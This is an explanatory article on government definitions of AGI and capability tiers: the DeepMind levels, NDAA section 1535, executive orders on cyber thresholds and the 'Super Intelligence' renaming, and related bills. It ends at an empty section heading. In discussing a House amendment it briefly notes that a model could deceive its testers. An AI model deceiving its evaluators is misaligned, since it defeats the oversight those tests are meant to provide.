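# Government definitions of AGI capability tiers and their use in intelligence, procurement and strategy

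## What an AGI tier is and who in government would use one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that could do most of what a human mind can do, unlike a program that does one job, such as playing chess. Several companies have said they intend to build it, but there is no agreement on what would count as success. This is awkward for governments, because an official who has to act when AGI arrives needs a way to tell that it has arrived.

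*Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) gave an early definition of "artificial general intelligence" while considering whether self-replicating factories and advanced AI would make peace between great powers unstable. Gubrud applied the term to systems at least as complex and fast as the human brain, which can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and which are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Such systems had to be able to take a person's place in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence data or planning a battle, but they did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

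METR's *AGI*, a short paper by a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, quotes this definition and also gives a common current one: a still hypothetical system that would do at least as well as people on "the vast majority of cognitive tasks". METR itself adopts a stricter definition, under which AGI can take over the large majority of non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complex projects that last for months. Unlike Gubrud's definition, METR's does not cover the physical world or the inner workings of the machine, but it adds a level of skill and a length of project. A model that could write software and legal analysis for months on end but could not fly an aircraft would be AGI under METR's definition but not under Gubrud's.

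*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight definitions of AGI in current use and concludes that AGI is "a family of related concepts". Language models drafted this RAND report, and RAND researchers checked and revised it. It also gives some evidence that the choice of definition matters. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116, although the two descriptions sound nearly synonymous. In policy exercises in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with the definition of AGI they used and the time they thought they had.

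### One line or a ladder

The simplest definition draws a single line between systems that are AGI and systems that are not. Laws and official orders that define the term at all have so far taken this form. Officials who rely on such a definition get only one signal, possibly too late. Sarma and colleagues point out that dangerous abilities, in hacking or biology for instance, may appear before AGI under any definition. They add that progress toward AGI is hard to judge because AI skills are uneven, with expert performance in one field alongside elementary failures in another. A system that beats people in 80 percent of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20 percent contains. In 1997, Gubrud similarly wrote that AI would probably develop through unexpected forms and bypass human equivalence.

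An AGI tier is one grade in an ordered set, or ladder, and each grade has a stated test for entry. To write a tier, an official has to choose at least one dimension on which to compare systems, such as breadth or the ability to work without supervision, and a threshold at which a system enters the tier. Researchers have published several ladders, and they disagree even on whether breadth should have two grades or five, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for describing AI systems. There is no sign that any government has adopted a ladder for AGI.

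*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) proposes AGI tiers based on several test scores. A system enters the "Safety Review" tier if it scores above 75 percent on a measure of breadth, above 0.85 on an index of how stable its abilities are, and above 0.7 on an index of whether its learning lasts after 72 hours. Entry triggers independent audits, outside attempts to break the system's safeguards, and publication of the results. The next tier has higher cut-offs (90 percent for breadth, 0.9 for stability) and brings restrictions on deployment. A system has to pass every test for a tier, which makes it harder for a developer to reach a high tier by training for one narrow score. The cut-offs are placeholders, and regulators would set the real ones using data on many models.

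### Capability, deployment and effects

A ladder can also be misleading if it treats three events as one. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built the system, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it starts to measurably affect productivity, jobs or national security. The gaps between these events can be long, as with electrification, which took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. They may also be short, since software spreads through the internet and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

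The distinction matters for tiers because different policies need different triggers. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is a security problem as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it. Retraining schemes can wait for evidence from the labour market, although Sarma and colleagues add that setting them up takes years of legislation and administration. A tier defined as "AI that transforms the economy" would therefore be no use to people who worry about pathogens.

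### How testers describe what a model can do

Placing a system in a tier means measuring what it can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare one model with another. Elicitation is the effort testers put into bringing out a model's abilities, for example by rewording instructions or allowing it more computation per question. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that testers may badly misjudge a model without good elicitation. They can miss abilities that the model doesn't display under default settings, or tune their method so closely to the test questions that the score overstates what the model can do.

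The harness ("scaffold" in the guide) is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test. The same model may do better in a better harness, so a score is hard to interpret if the harness isn't described.

A time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Testers record how long each task takes a skilled person, then find the length at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, often half the time. Sarma and colleagues report that METR estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. This means the model completed about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long, regardless of how long the model itself ran.

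### Three officials and their decisions

In March 2025, Mitre (2025) asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a leading company announced a model that could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human ones. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, recommended that the government understand the state of the technology, look for national security uses, and prepare for contingencies. Those jobs fall roughly to three kinds of official, each of whom would use a tier for a different purpose.

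An intelligence officer has to decide what to look for abroad. Mitre's contingencies include a technological surprise in which China gets ahead, and the officer's job is to make such a surprise less likely. If a new capability first exists inside the company that built it, a foreign officer will rarely be able to test it. The officer relies on indirect signs, such as chip purchases, data centre construction, technical papers and staff movements, along with whatever human sources can add. A tier helps the officer if it can be translated into signs like these.

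A contracting officer decides what to require from a supplier and what to pay for. Access is much less of a problem here, because the government can make test results a condition of the sale or run its own trial. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, lists procurement specialists among the people who use reports of AI tests. The officer's problem is whether the results are relevant to the intended use. The international guide gives the example of a hiring tool, where one employer may care most about missing no strong candidate and another about filtering out weak ones. Neither employer could use a general grade to decide which product to buy.

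A planner decides when to tighten security at laboratories, open talks with another government or ask the legislature for money, and would use a tier mainly to time these decisions. The tier has to trigger a warning early enough for the response to be ready, but not so often that ministers start to ignore the warnings.

### Four tests of a usable tier

These decisions suggest some minimum conditions. The first is that somebody can observe whether a system meets the tier's test. Gubrud's comparison with the complexity and speed of the brain is hard to apply because, as Sarma and colleagues note, estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by orders of magnitude depending on what researchers measure and how. METR's months-long projects are observable in principle, but a test that lasts for months is slow and expensive. A test can also measure the wrong thing. Researchers found that GPT-4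 could guess missing answer options in MMLU, a well-known test of knowledge in 57 subjects, 57 percent of the time, which raises the suspicion that it had seen the questions in training. A high score on that test was therefore weaker evidence of knowledge than it seemed.

Two assessors working separately should also reach the same answer. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", and Sarma and colleagues object that this leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. Two honest assessors could therefore disagree about whether a system qualifies. A numerical score solves only part of this problem, because the result can depend on how the test is run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists choices that can change a result, including how much reasoning effort the model may use, whether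 its safeguards are on, and which company hosts it, since different hosts may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. A tier defined by a score must therefore also specify the test conditions. Where graders use judgement, the network suggests measuring how far they agree.

The third condition is that the tier is tied to a decision, so that some official acts differently when a system enters it. The audits in *From Checklists to Clusters* meet this condition. Sarma and colleagues propose a looser tie, in which planners should revise any strategy that assumes AGI is far off if AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own or automate more than half of AI research. Yet they are wary of "trip wires" that trigger automatic responses. AI has already passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and no single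 milestone changed policy dramatically. They infer that thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that people will dispute what they mean once they are reached. This seems a good argument against automatic responses but a weaker one against tiers, because a milestone is unlikely to change policy if nobody has tied a decision to it. A tier could require officials to hold a review by a certain date and leave the outcome to them.

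Finally, the government has to be able to revise the tier. In 2020 GPT-3 scored about 43 percent on MMLU, against roughly 90 percent for human experts. GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent in 2023, and many leading models have since scored in the high 80s. A tier with a threshold of 85 percent would have identified an exceptional model in 2023, but many leading models would have qualified soon afterwards. If a ministry copies a company's definition into its rules, the company may also change that definition later for its own reasons. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) uses the term "definition-takers" for those who buy and regulate AI against thresholds that they did not write and cannot revise, and it places most actors other than the frontier laboratories in that position.

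Revising a test makes it harder for assessors to agree, because they may use different editions. The international guide recommends a partial remedy for AI tests, borrowed from software engineering, which is to number every version and mark large changes differently from small ones. A contract or plan can then cite the version it relies on.

### Why one tier may not serve everyone

Suppose a government defines its third tier by the amount of computation used to train a model. The intelligence officer could use this definition, because computation needs chips, buildings and electricity, which an analyst can estimate from outside even if the developer keeps the exact figures secret. The contracting officer would learn almost nothing from it, because two models in the same tier might differ greatly at drafting letters about benefits, the job the agency wants to pay for. Sarma and colleagues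 call thresholds of this kind crude, because the amount of computation does not determine what a model can do, and developers can adjust their training to stay under the limit.

Now suppose the government defines the tier by performance on several hundred examples of that job, which it keeps secret and runs under fixed conditions. This test meets the contracting officer's needs, but the intelligence officer will find no foreign laboratory willing to take it. The planner can use the results for models sold domestically, but will get no warning from them about a model that a company or another government has built and not released.

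## What governments have written so far

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, advised the US Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Commission wrote that AGI generally means systems that at least match people "across all cognitive domains" and, a much harder condition to meet, that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The Commission only gives advice, so this definition has no legal force.

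A model that worked as well as a competent professional in every field would match people across all domains without surpassing the best of them at anything. Researchers usually call a system that surpasses the best people at everything superintelligence. Unless a programme's goal distinguishes between the two, Congress would not know which it was paying for or when to stop. The original Manhattan Project had a clearer goal, since it is easy to tell whether a bomb explodes.

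The Commission proposed that Congress authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also proposed that the defence secretary give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher of two ratings that oblige suppliers to fill defence orders ahead of other work. Both measures would start at once, and the definition of AGI would matter only at the end of the race, because neither requires anyone to decide whether a system qualifies.

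The Commission instead compared the two countries on advanced chips, computing and cloud capacity, AI models and data, and concluded that China was having mixed success. Such comparisons can show which country has more chips or better models, but they show little about how far either is from a system that beats the sharpest human minds at every task. Congress could therefore have funded the race without an agreed way to measure which country was ahead.

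### A definition that Congress left out

*S. 2604*, introduced by Senator Mike Rounds on 31 July 2025, would require the defence secretary to set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" of senior officials. The bill uses a less demanding definition of AGI, covering AI systems with the "potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems built for specific tasks.

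"Most" is easier to satisfy than the Commission's "all" and "every". "Potential" makes the definition easier still to meet, because an assessor need not see the system perform the tasks. Two assessors could agree on a model's every test score and still disagree about its potential. The definition also doesn't make clear whether "human intelligence" means that of an ordinary adult or an expert. This vagueness would be a serious problem in a contract or a treaty, though it would do little harm in a committee that only studies the future.

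In December 2025 Congress enacted much of the text of Rounds's bill as section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for the 2026 fiscal year, the annual law that sets policy for the Department of Defense. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the section. The committee's members and deadlines are the same as in the bill, but its name and the list of definitions are different. Congress defined "artificial intelligence" by reference to an earlier defence act and "innovation ecosystem" as a regional network of companies, universities and government bodies. It used "artificial general intelligence" four times but did not define it.

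It isn't clear why Congress dropped the definition, but other changes suggest a broader and more cautious job for the committee. Rounds wanted a strategy for adopting AGI, including new ways to pay for it, such as purchase commitments and loan guarantees. The enacted section instead calls for a strategy on "advanced or general purpose artificial intelligence" and an estimate of broad resource needs. Today's chatbots are general purpose, so the committee can examine systems the department already uses. Congress also added an assessment of whether people could override AI in military operations.

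Because the draft law did not define AGI, DefenseScoop's news report *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used a description from IBM, in which AGI can "match or exceed the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task". This is stricter than Rounds's wording, and it comes from a company that sells AI. Pentagon officials could easily do the same, and a vendor's definition would then enter defence policy without Congress having voted for it.

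Leaving the term out of the statute has some merit if the committee defines it instead. Congress is slow to amend its definitions, while a committee with access to intelligence and test results could write a better one and revise it as the technology changes. However, section 1535 does not require the committee to write a definition.

The section uses a comparison with existing systems instead of a definition. The committee must make policy for systems "more advanced than any existing advanced artificial intelligence systems", including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The wording suggests a rough order, from existing systems to more advanced ones, then to systems near AGI and finally to AGI, but the section contains no test for any of these steps. "Existing" is also ambiguous. If it means existing in December 2025, many later models may already qualify. If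 it means existing on the day an official reads the law, only systems that have not yet been built can qualify.

### What the steering committee has to do

Section 1535 gives the committee six duties:

- make policy on evaluating, adopting, governing and reducing the risks of systems beyond the present ones;
- forecast which models and supporting technologies could lead to AGI, from new chip designs to AI agents;
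- assess where adversaries are heading, including any attempt to build AGI;
- analyse how advanced AI in the department's networks might affect future commanders;
- write a strategy for adoption and oversight, with safeguards for human decisions and measurable goals;
- study how adversaries might use advanced AI and develop ways to defend against it.

The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair the committee. Its members include the under secretaries for acquisition and for intelligence, who head two of the groups that might use AGI tiers. Congress did not name the under secretary for policy, whose office works on defence strategy, but the defence secretary can add representatives from other parts of the department.

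The secretary had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, and it has to meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. All of the section's requirements end on 31 December 2027, eleven months after the report is due. After that, nobody would be responsible for revising any definitions in the report unless the job had been given to someone else.

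Senator Jim Banks wrote to the defence secretary on 3 March 2026 to ask for a staff briefing on plans for the committee. Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) described the committee as "nascent". If the secretary kept to the April deadline, the committee should have met at least twice by the start of October. There seems to be no public account of a meeting, but the law does not require the committee to announce meetings, so this is weak evidence that none took place.

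In his letter, reproduced in Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), Banks asked for an estimate of the gap between American and Chinese systems in "key areas such as model performance and aggregate training compute". He also asked whether AI could speed up AI research so much that one country gained an enduring lead, and how the United States would detect secret data centres. The committee could answer nearly all his questions without deciding whether any system is AGI, but it would need a scale for comparing systems, and neither the letter nor section 1535 provides one.

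### A threshold for hacking ability

On 2 June 2026, the White House set up a different kind of test in an order that does not address AGI. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber abilities of AI models and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and the security of government systems, makes that decision after consulting other officials.

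The agencies had to design a voluntary scheme under which a developer can ask whether an unfinished model qualifies for designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help defenders such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate.

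This is more usable than anything in section 1535 because the order specifies who decides and which ability to measure, and officials can act on the result. They also have to maintain the benchmarking process, so they can change the tests as models improve. The secrecy is a drawback, because outside assessors cannot repeat a classified test and developers learn the results only if the agencies choose to share them. The order also rules out mandatory licences for new models, so a company that stays out of the scheme can release a powerful model without the NSA seeing it first.

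The order still has only one threshold, for one ability. It would treat a model that fell just short of that threshold the same as a weak model, even if the model were excellent at designing pathogens.

### A request for tiers

Two weeks later, Representative Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed that the Pentagon define AGI capability tiers. It called for an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" in the department's chief AI office. The office would study what AGI means for national security, analyse competition with China and other adversaries, and develop countermeasures against their military AI.

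One paragraph of the amendment would require the office to maintain an "internal set of definitions" that "characterizes tiers of artificial general intelligence". The definitions would inform intelligence collection, procurement and national strategy. They would emphasise six kinds of ability: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear work; advanced cyber operations; model autonomy; strategic deception; military research; and research that produces more powerful AI.

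Harrigan's amendment leaves the design of the tiers to the department. It does not specify the number of tiers, the cut-offs or the tests, or explain how an official should place a system that is strong in cyber operations and weak in biology. Leaving out these details is probably sensible, since a statute is a bad place for a benchmark score. But the office would have to give Congress measurable benchmarks and milestones for each of its duties within 180 days, so legislators would have some way to check whether work on the tiers was progressing.

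The amendment also defines AGI, but the definition fits the tiers badly. AGI would mean systems that "match or exceed human expert performance across a wide variety of domains". The examples include weapons-related science, cyber offence, model autonomy, persuasion, research and self-improvement. An assessor can compare a model with a skilled hacker, but there are no human experts in model autonomy or self-improvement to compare it with. The definition also leaves unclear whether a system must reach expert level in every example or only in enough of them to make up a wide variety. The list includes persuasion, whereas the tiers are supposed to emphasise strategic deception. The two are different, because a model can persuade people with true statements or deceive its testers without being very persuasive.

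The phrase "tiers of artificial general intelligence" poses a further problem. If AGI begins at expert level, the phrase literally means grades above that level, but a planner who wants warning needs grades below it. The emphasis on dangerous abilities suggests that the department could include weaker systems, and it would probably do so, but "tiers of advanced AI capability, including AGI" would have made this clear.

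Another paragraph of the amendment would require the office to define a separate category of systems with "critical capabilities" that would gravely threaten national security if an adversary acquired or stole them. The office would then plan how to stop them from spreading, possibly by borrowing from the rules for nuclear secrets. The department could end up with a definition of AGI, a ladder of tiers and a list of critical systems, and Harrigan did not explain how they would fit together. The simplest solution would be to make "critical" one of the tiers. Otherwise a system might be in a low tier and on the critical list at the same time, and data centre security staff would need to know which classification to follow.

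Because the definitions would be internal, the department would not have to publish them. There are good reasons to keep some of them secret, since an adversary could learn from them what American analysts look for. But a supplier cannot meet a procurement requirement it isn't allowed to see, so the department would need a public version for contracts, or at least one it could share with bidders.

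Section 1535 takes its definition of AI from subsection (g) of a provision in the 2019 defence act. Harrigan's amendment would insert a new subsection into that provision and change (g) to (h), so section 1535 would cite the wrong text unless Congress also corrected the reference.

Harrigan submitted his text for the fiscal year 2027 defence bill, but it is unclear whether the House took it up. Congress had not finished the bill by 1 December 2026, so the request for tiers was still a proposal and the Pentagon had no duty to carry it out. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers were still circulating language on chip exports to add to the final version.

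### A bill to ban superintelligence

Other legislators want to stop the most advanced systems from being built. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced legislation on 23 September 2026 that would pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place. This appears to be the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House), which uses 10²⁵ computing operations as a trigger.

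Unlike a study committee, a ban on systems that surpass people has to take effect before such a system exists. Officials therefore need an earlier sign, and they can use the amount of computation because a developer can estimate it before starting. Like any other computation threshold, this trigger is crude, and it may catch a harmless model while missing a dangerous one.

Some legislators are looking at companies' conduct instead. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act. Her new version would require companies to disclose recursive self-improvement, where AI does most of the work of building the next models, and submit to audits of it. An auditor could look for this in a company's records without deciding whether the company had reached AGI. Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends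 in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### The renaming of AI

On 29 September 2026, less than a week after Sanders introduced his bill, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Existing regulations, contracts and grants can keep the old terms. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which prints the full text, describes the change as an attempt to improve the technology's public image. It cites a poll in which 71 percent of respondents preferred stricter limits on AI.

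Trump gave a similar explanation to the UN General Assembly, saying that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk. The White House argued in its fact sheet that the new name "conveys the true capabilities of the technologies being developed today".

The order justifies the name SI by pointing to frontier systems, but defines it as exactly what federal law already calls artificial intelligence. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the statute covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people have set. This includes the most advanced models, but also a program that flags suspicious card payments. Daniel Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, notes that some experts call the term "more aspirational than accurate".

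Agencies have begun to comply. The Pentagon's chief AI office, which would have written Harrigan's tiers, is now the Super Intelligence Office, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Its programmes and requests for bids continue as before. The departments of the Treasury, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and State have changed the title of their chief AI officers to "chief SI officer". Harrigan's amendment would still apply after this change because it allows the defence secretary to designate a successor to the official it names.

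Anyone writing tiers now has trouble naming the grade above AGI. "Superintelligence" was the obvious choice, and Sanders wants to ban what researchers mean by it. But in federal documents "super intelligence", written as two words, now covers the card-payment program. An intelligence report on "Chinese SI" could be about a system that outperforms every human scientist or about a shopping website, and readers would have to work out which from the context. The order does not mention AGI, so agencies can presumably keep using that term, although AGI, which nobody is known to have built, now sounds less advanced than the SI that agencies use every day.

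The steering committee may soon face this problem. Agencies must use the new name in reports, among other documents, so when the deputy defence secretary reports to Congress in January, the report may have to use the term "Super Intelligence" even though the law calls the committee the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Numbered tiers would avoid much of the confusion, because a label such as "Tier 4" has no meaning until someone defines it.

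The order could still lead to a real distinction in law. It gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition of SI to the president. He also had to assess whether the new definition should change or replace the existing one for AI. It is unclear whether he has submitted a proposal, and the order does not require him or the president to publish one.

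If Congress kept the present definition of AI and added a narrower one for the most advanced systems, SI would become a kind of upper tier. If it replaced the broad definition with a narrow one, many ordinary systems would fall outside the laws that now cover them. According to Mondaq, agencies have built contract terms, reporting duties and grant programmes on the current wording, so changing it could have wide effects. Congress could also change the name and leave the scope alone, which would not disrupt those rules.

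The order calls for a definition that reflects the capabilities in its opening section, but these would be very hard to test. They include amplifying human ingenuity and helping people achieve what was previously impossible, both of which a search engine arguably does. To turn the definition into an upper tier, Kratsios would have to add something an assessor can measure, such as the cyber tests in Executive Order 14409.

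### One model under seven texts

A hypothetical model might work at expert level in software, law, biology and hacking, but persuade people badly and lose track of projects that last more than a week. It would fail the Commission's definition because it doesn't win at every task. It would probably meet Rounds's, which requires only potential across most tasks. Section 1535 would leave the decision to the committee. The NSA might well designate the model because of its hacking ability, and would have no interest in its legal work. Harrigan's definition would exclude it if his examples are requirements, but might include it if they are only illustrations. Whether it triggers the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would depend on how much computation the developer used. Executive Order 14434's definition of Super Intelligence would cover both this model and the card-payment program.

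| Text | Legal status | Operative wording | Graded? | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission recommendation, November 2024 | Advice to Congress | AGI would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task" | No | Nothing on arrival; AGI is the goal of a proposed programme |
| S. 2604, July 2025 | Bill | AGI has the "potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks" | No | A steering committee on AGI |
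| Section 1535, December 2025 | Law until 31 December 2027 | Systems that "approach or achieve" AGI, with no definition of AGI | No | Studies, policy and a report due 31 January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Executive order | A "covered frontier model", judged on cyber ability | No, one threshold | Voluntary early access for the government; possible access for defenders |
| House amendment, June 2026 | Proposal | AGI matches human experts across "a wide variety of domains" | Calls for tiers but contains none | Definitions to inform collection, procurement and strategy |
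| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Bill | 10²⁵ computing operations | No, one threshold | Limits on advanced AI development |
| Executive Order 14434, September 2026 | Executive order | "Super Intelligence" means whatever the law calls AI | No | New terminology and a proposal for a legal definition |

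## Tiers that compare AI with people

A Pentagon office ordered to write AGI tiers could build on several sets that AI companies and academics have already published. Most of these compare AI with people. A system moves up a tier when it outperforms more people or takes over a larger role from them. Officials can easily understand this, but they still have to decide which people to compare the system with, and on which tasks.

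### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

The best-known ladder comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, has made use of it. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, examined nine definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them:

- Define AGI by what a system can do and ignore how it does it, which rules out tests for consciousness or for resemblance to a brain.
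- Measure both generality, meaning the range of tasks, and performance, meaning how well the system does each one.
- Require cognitive tasks but not physical ones. Include "metacognitive" tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
- Judge a system's potential, whether or not anyone has deployed it.
- Choose tasks that resemble things people value in real life, even if a computer can't easily score them.
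- Describe a path with several stages instead of a single endpoint.

Senator Rounds's definition also contains the word "potential", but Morris and colleagues use the word in a way that an assessor can check. A system must demonstrate that it can do the tasks, but it need not be on sale. They don't require deployment because legal or social obstacles can keep a capable system off the market.

The principles lead to a grid with a row for each level of performance and two columns, one for narrow systems built for a clearly scoped task and one for general systems that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks. From Level 2 upwards, the thresholds are percentiles of skilled adults. A system at the 90th percentile does at least as well as 90 percent of people with the relevant skill.

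| Level | Performance needed | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
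| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None; this would be artificial superintelligence |

The grid helps officials translate between rival definitions. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best matches many of the definitions they examined, while the one in OpenAI's charter is closer to Exceptional AGI. By the same reasoning, the definition in Rounds's bill would fall roughly at Level 2, and the one in Harrigan's amendment, which refers to "human expert performance", would fall roughly at Level 3. The U.S.-China Commission describes a system that beats the sharpest minds at every task, which would be at Level 5 or beyond.

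The names of the levels also give a meaning to Harrigan's phrase "tiers of artificial general intelligence", because Emerging AGI starts well below expert level. But the ChatGPT of 2023 already counted as a kind of AGI on this scale, so a law that used these names but referred to "AGI" without specifying a level would cover many ordinary chatbots.

### Placing ChatGPT in the grid

Morris and colleagues classified ChatGPT in September 2023. Under their method, an assessor first chooses the narrow or general column, then rates the system on each task. ChatGPT belonged in the general column because it could attempt many unrelated tasks. It was Competent (Level 2) at short essays and simple programming, but Emerging (Level 1) at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right. The overall level is the one the system reaches on most tasks, so ChatGPT was at Level 1. An assessor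 who looked only at its short essays would have put it in the narrow column at Level 2.

Morris and colleagues did not base this placement on a formal test, and they call their examples approximate. They did not propose a benchmark because they thought choosing the tasks needed many organisations and disciplines. They also did not set the share of tasks that a system must pass, but they expected it to be very high and still below 100 percent, since people's abilities are uneven too.

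Because the rule doesn't set the required share of tasks, two assessors could agree on every score and still place a model three levels apart. Suppose a model is tested on 100 tasks. It reaches the 99th percentile on 55 of them, the 90th on another 15 and the 50th on another 10, and does no better than an unskilled person on the last 20. If the rule requires more than half the tasks, the model is Exceptional. If it requires 80 percent, the model is Competent, and at 90 percent it is Emerging.

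The grid is even cruder for breadth, with only two columns. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised it for this reason, according to *Defining AI Agents*. Their own scheme, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has five levels of generality, and only a system that can do every human cognitive task in all domains reaches the top. Five levels would let an official record that a model had become broader without becoming better at anything it already did, but they would also add three more boundaries that people could dispute.

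### A separate scale for autonomy

Morris and colleagues describe autonomy on a second scale, because a very capable system need not act alone. This scale is based on how a person and an AI system divide the work. At Level 0 the person does everything. At Level 1 the AI is a tool for minor sub-tasks, such as checking grammar, and at Level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work on request, such as summarising a set of documents. At Level 3 it is an equal collaborator. At Level 4 it leads, and the person gives guidance or takes on parts of the job. At Level 5 it is an agent that works without human control.

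Greater capability makes more autonomy practical. Morris and colleagues expected the consultant role to suit Emerging AGI and the fully autonomous role to need Exceptional AGI or better. But people decide how much autonomy to allow. A ministry could buy an Expert-level model and use it only to check spelling, and a company could give a system more autonomy than it can handle, so an official can't infer capability from autonomy. Autonomy can also change much faster than capability. A new capability usually requires a new model, but a customer can give an existing model more autonomy in an afternoon by letting it send emails without approval.

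### What the driving levels settled and confused

Morris and colleagues took inspiration from the levels of driving automation that SAE International, an engineering society, first published in 2014. They credit those levels with clarifying discussions of policy and progress, but US experience only partly supports this.

SAE's six levels describe how a driver and a vehicle share the driving. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road. At Level 3 the car monitors the road, and the driver must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 system needs no driver within set limits, such as one district of a city, and a Level 5 system could drive anywhere a person could. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, issued its own five-level scheme in 2013 but replaced it with SAE's in its Federal Automated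 Vehicles Policy of September 2016.

This gave the regulator, the states and the manufacturers one vocabulary. An important boundary lies between Levels 2 and 3, where the machine takes over watching the road from the person. NHTSA later used that boundary in its 2021 general order, which required companies to report crashes that involved automated features and covered a wider range of crashes for Levels 3 to 5 than for Level 2.

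The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do, rather than on a test result. The numbers are therefore not grades of quality, though they are easy to mistake for them. A shuttle that follows one fixed route around a campus may be Level 4, while a car that can steer itself on most roads while a driver supervises is Level 2, even if its software is far more sophisticated. Neither number measures how often the vehicle crashes.

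The driving-automation levels did not stop companies from using more impressive names. Tesla sold a Level 2 package as "Full Self-Driving", and in 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused the company of misleading buyers. The shared scale did help the regulator and Tesla's critics point out that the name implied a higher level than the package had.

The SAE levels worked best where they settled who was responsible, since two assessors can usually find out from a car's manual who has to watch the road. A manual won't show whether a model writes better than 90 percent of skilled adults, so the driving precedent is a good argument for the autonomy scale but a weaker one for the performance levels. Officials would also have to say which scale they mean, because a car at SAE Level 5 would probably be a narrow AI at Level 4 or 5 on the performance scale of Morris and colleagues.

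### OpenAI's ladder of roles

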